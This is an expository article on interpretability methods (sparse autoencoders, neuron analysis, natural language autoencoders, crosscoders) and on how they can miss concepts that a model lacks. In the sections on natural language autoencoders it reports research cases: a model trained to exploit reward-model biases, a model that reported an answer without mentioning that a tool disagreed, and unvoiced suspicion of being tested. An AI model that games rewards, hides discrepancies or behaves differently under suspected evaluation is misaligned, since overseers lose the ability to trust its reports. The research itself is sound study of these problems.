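$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

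Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers that detect entry $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The second penalises activity, which pushes most entries to zero on each token. In dictionaries of up to 33.6 million entries, fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

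In the earlier two-dimensional example, "is a musician" was the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden state was (2, 1). Suppose (0.8, −0.6) represents "is American". The hidden state is 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, so a dictionary with both entries can reconstruct it exactly. A dictionary with only the musician entry reconstructs (1.2, 1.6) and leaves the "is American" part as error. The autoencoders for Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its hidden states, so the unexplained part, up to 35%, could include concepts that have no dictionary entry.

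Researchers name an entry by reading the passages that activate it most. They can check the name by changing the entry's activity and seeing how the output changes. One entry was active on mistakes in Python, C and Scheme code, including the misspelled variable "rihgt", but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened it while Sonnet read correct code, the model invented an error message.

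Without such a check, an entry is weak evidence that the model has learned a concept. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a careless analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

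### When a concept has no entry

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries had entries for particular concepts. They gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five entries most active on the phrase's last token. Sonnet then explained what activates each entry, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically mentioned the concept.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of individual streets in many of them, yet the researchers found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. The gap was therefore evidently in the dictionary rather than the model. The test covered only the top five entries per phrase, so a borough whose own entry ranked lower would also have counted as missing.

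How often a concept appears in text largely determined whether it had an entry. Templeton and colleagues measured this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 examples of each. An entry became more likely than not at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use:

| Dictionary size | Unused entries | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
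| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use. Some of the entries counted as unused may represent rare concepts. The check for unused entries covered 10 million tokens, so an entry for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens had about a 90% chance of looking unused.

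The autoencoders were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining text, so a concept that was rare in the dictionary's training data was also rare in the model's. The frequency results therefore can't show whether a missing feature reflects a poor dictionary or a poor representation in the model. The borough example does show a gap in the dictionary, because Sonnet could name boroughs that had no feature.

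A dictionary with no entry for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other entries. For example, Templeton and colleagues suggest that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

### Which concepts get left out

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of which concepts lose out. Suppose a concept occurs on a share $p$ of tokens and adds a direction of length $a$ to the hidden state, at right angles to everything else. Without an entry, each occurrence costs $a^2$ in reconstruction error. With an entry of activity $f$ and a direction of length one, it costs

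$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The entry then saves an average of

$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

per token. A concept with $a$ below $\lambda/2$ never gets an entry, however common it is. Among the stronger concepts, a dictionary with limited room should keep those with the largest savings.

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a concept of strength 1 that occurs once in a thousand tokens saves 0.00081. A concept three times as strong that occurs only once in a million tokens saves about a hundredth as much. In text where the second concept also occurs once in a thousand tokens, it saves 0.0084, ten times as much as the first, and should easily get a dictionary entry.

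In 2024 Muhamed, Diab and Smith trained specialised autoencoders on text selected for a particular subject and recovered rare concepts that general autoencoders had missed. The researcher has to choose the subject first, so the method is better for investigating a suspected gap than for discovering an unknown one.

The same calculation suggests why a dictionary can fail on unfamiliar text. Its entries cover only concepts that were frequent enough in its training text to be worth including. If a new document mentions a concept that was too rare to include, the dictionary has no entry for it, even if the concept appears in every sentence. Two concepts that always appeared together in training may also share an entry, which gives a false reading when only one of them is present. A model's own blind spots are probably also most common on unfamiliar text, where the dictionary is least reliable.

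Dictionary size also affects how finely the entries divide a subject. The smallest dictionary for Sonnet had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. A group of entries about earthquakes had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. So a researcher who finds no entry for a neighbourhood needs to check whether a broader entry covers it.

A less obvious problem is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" as perpendicular directions of length one. On the word "short", two separate entries would have a total activity of 2. A single entry along the diagonal reconstructs the same hidden state with an activity of about 1.41, which reduces the penalty by 29%. The dictionary may therefore learn an entry for "short" that includes its first letter, while the general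 "begins with S" entry stays inactive on that word. Someone who checked only the general entry might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

Researchers would need to know how reliably an entry is active when its concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found hard to measure. They got an encouraging result for the Golden Gate Bridge entry. It had the highest average activity of any entry on the opening of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in every language they show, including Japanese, Russian and Greek.

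### Reading single neurons instead

Neurons avoid part of this problem because a model has a fixed set of them, which researchers can find without training a dictionary. No neuron will be missing because the researchers' text covered too little. The old objection that most neurons mix unrelated concepts has also weakened. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's computations involve about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

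Based on preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About another 7% have two related jobs. Some neurons that seem to mix concepts represent a single concept that grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

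Tigges and colleagues tested a newer Qwen model more formally. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised sub-networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. A second model that had only a short written description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

It isn't clear how far this holds for other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with fewer than 300 dictionary entries for Sonnet's middle layer. This comparison favors the dictionary because it leaves out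 much more of the hidden state. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

Even if each neuron usually represents a single concept, a list of neurons can omit concepts the model has. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so a model may represent a rare moth only as a combination of neurons for moths, wings and a region. Cammarata's image models had neurons for coarser concepts when they had less capacity, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If language models behave similarly, a missing distinction might show up as a neuron that responds equally to things the model should tell apart.

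Neurons can also reveal knowledge that a model no longer expresses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models after "unlearning", extra training meant to make them forget a hazardous subject. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so the models' answers alone would wrongly suggest that it is missing.

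### Scoring a model concept by concept

Even a complete dictionary would only list a model's concepts, without indicating how well the model uses them. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, combine a dictionary with benchmarks, the standard tests of model performance. For each question $i$, they calculate the average activity $s_{c,i}$ of concept $c$ per token. The model's score on that concept is then an average of its results $m_i$, weighted by how active the concept was:

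$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Suppose a concept about palindromes has activities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. Its overall accuracy is 67%, but its palindrome score is only 0.2.

Bohacek and colleagues applied this method to five open models and reported their main results for Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks. The model did best on concepts such as loops in computer code and promises to help. It did worst on concepts such as palindromes, cooking times, the addition sign and polite refusals. Several of these weaknesses were already known in language models, which supports the method.

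A second score measures how well the benchmarks cover each concept. All ten benchmarks missed the same 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, such as explaining why the assistant needs more information. In additional tests, SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, had little on compilers or security, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not cover the Cuban Missile Crisis.

When Bohacek and colleagues randomly dropped a fifth of the questions 100 times, the model scores stayed stable, with a standard deviation of 0.014. But they caution that a low score may only mean that the concept tends to be active on hard questions. The refusal results need particular care. Concepts about setting boundaries were among the worst-scoring, but similar concepts were also among the least covered, so the scores may rest on a few weak activations in questions that don't test how a model refuses, such as maths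 problems.

The method also works with another model's dictionary. One made for Gemma 2 2B gave similar themes for Llama. This makes the method easier to use, but it also suggests that the scores partly reflect the questions rather than Llama's own concepts.

More fundamentally, the method can't detect a concept that the model lacks entirely, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. Such a concept has no activity and therefore no score. If a model trained on text from before 1913 failed every question about transistors, the failures would lower its scores for whatever concepts were active, such as electricity or metal, but no entry would be labelled "transistor".

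### Turning hidden states into sentences

A dictionary can describe a hidden state only with its own entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the entries with free text. Their system has two parts. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training minimises the average squared error:

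$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

Here AV is the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor and $z$ the explanation.

Both parts start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. Without further training, the copies produce nonsense, because a model does not normally receive its own middle-layer states as input tokens. Both parts therefore train first on text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations from which the reconstructor can recover the hidden state, while the reconstructor learns directly from the correct hidden states.

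The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The score is 0 for always guessing the average hidden state $\bar{h}$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone brought it to 0.3–0.4, and full training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

The two parts could learn a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

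The explanations helped researchers work out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language during testing. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian well before that word, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't change the language of the reply. The model seemed strongly inclined to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the request into English but left the response in its original language. These examples had trained the model to guess a user's unstated native language from slight cues.

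Another case is closer to the conflicts between expectation and input described earlier. Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this.

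Details in the explanations are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

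The squared error may be partly responsible. For the two moths whose directions overlap by 0.9, an explanation that omits the moth leaves an error of 1 from that part of the hidden state, while one that names the wrong moth leaves an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.9$, or 0.2. A wrong but related name therefore removes 80% of the error that the right name would remove, so the squared error favors guessing over leaving the name out.

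If an explanation doesn't mention a concept, that is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the explanations for tokens right next to those remarks didn't mention the suspicion. On seven of sixteen evaluations, however, the explanations indicated such suspicions in over 5% of responses, although the model never expressed any in writing.

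### Whether the explanations share the model's blind spots

Starting from copies helps because the copies have the model's knowledge as well as its gaps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the reward model, the program that scores responses during post-training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models' biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. Natural language explanations mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes the Oxford study, although the verbalizer's training text contained neither.

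The explanations could fill a gap in the dictionary because the verbalizer had inherited the concept from the model. By the same reasoning, the verbalizer should lack any concept the model lacks. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and the evaluations by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues all concern information the model was expected to have.

Suppose researchers built a verbalizer and a reconstructor from a model trained on text up to 1913, then gave the model a page about transistors. Its hidden state might represent something like "unfamiliar electrical part". The verbalizer could describe that state accurately, and the reconstructor could recover it almost perfectly from the description. The high reconstruction score would mean that the explanation matched the hidden state, but not that the hidden state matched the page. A knowledgeable reader could notice that the description was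 vague, but only by comparing it with the page.

Concepts that the model has but can't put into words are a different case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training, which a model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this possibility in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they found that the representations a model can report are only a small part of its internal processing.

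Training rewards the verbalizer for putting such concepts into words, because anything it leaves out increases the error, but the reward is tiny for rare concepts. If a concept accounts for 1% of the variance in one hidden state in a million, describing it perfectly would raise the overall score by about 0.00000001. Dictionaries miss rare concepts for much the same reason, and the unexplained 20–40% of the variance could include many of them.

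The summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 might counteract some of this, since they come from a different model that may have concepts the copies lack. But they teach the verbalizer what to write about a text and can't add a missing distinction to the hidden states it reads.

Talkie and its modern twin would make a good test. Researchers could train two verbalizers to describe talkie's hidden states, one starting as a copy of talkie and the other as a copy of the twin. If only the second wrote "computer" for passages about computers, the first would probably have inherited talkie's blind spot. The second might also be guessing from related clues, so the researchers would need to check whether its descriptions could distinguish two modern inventions that talkie's hidden states don't.

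### Comparing models with each other and with people

To expose an absence, researchers need something that has the concept. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a second model for this. It is a sparse autoencoder with one shared set of entries for two models that read the same text. Each entry has a single activity but two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

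The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the entry:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 1 means only model B uses it, so model A may lack the concept.

The activity penalty can also make a weakly represented concept look missing here. If a concept is active with strength 1 but contributes less than $\lambda/2$ to model A's hidden state, the penalty can push its direction in A to zero, by the same calculation as for ordinary dictionaries. In 2025 Minder and colleagues found this kind of error when they compared base models with their chat versions, and reduced it by replacing the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active entries.

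Talkie and its twin would also help measure how well the crosscoder detects missing concepts, by the share of post-1930 inventions it correctly assigns to the twin. The crosscoder would still miss any concept that both models lack, which is a serious limit if most models learn from similar text.

People can supply some of those concepts, but sometimes the comparison shows that people lack a concept the model has. In 2023 Schut and colleagues searched for chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself without studying human games. They looked for directions in its hidden states that separated its chosen line of play from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero play similar positions better and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

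Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four improved. With so few players, ordinary practice might explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that at least some of the concepts were real and unfamiliar to experts.

Researchers could adapt the teaching step to look for concepts that a language model lacks. They could train the model on a few examples of a concept that people use, then test it on new examples. Rapid improvement would suggest that the model already had most of what it needed, while slow improvement would suggest that it had to learn the concept from scratch. Some concepts take more examples to learn than others, so researchers would have to compare the model's improvement with its improvement on equally difficult concepts that it is known to have.
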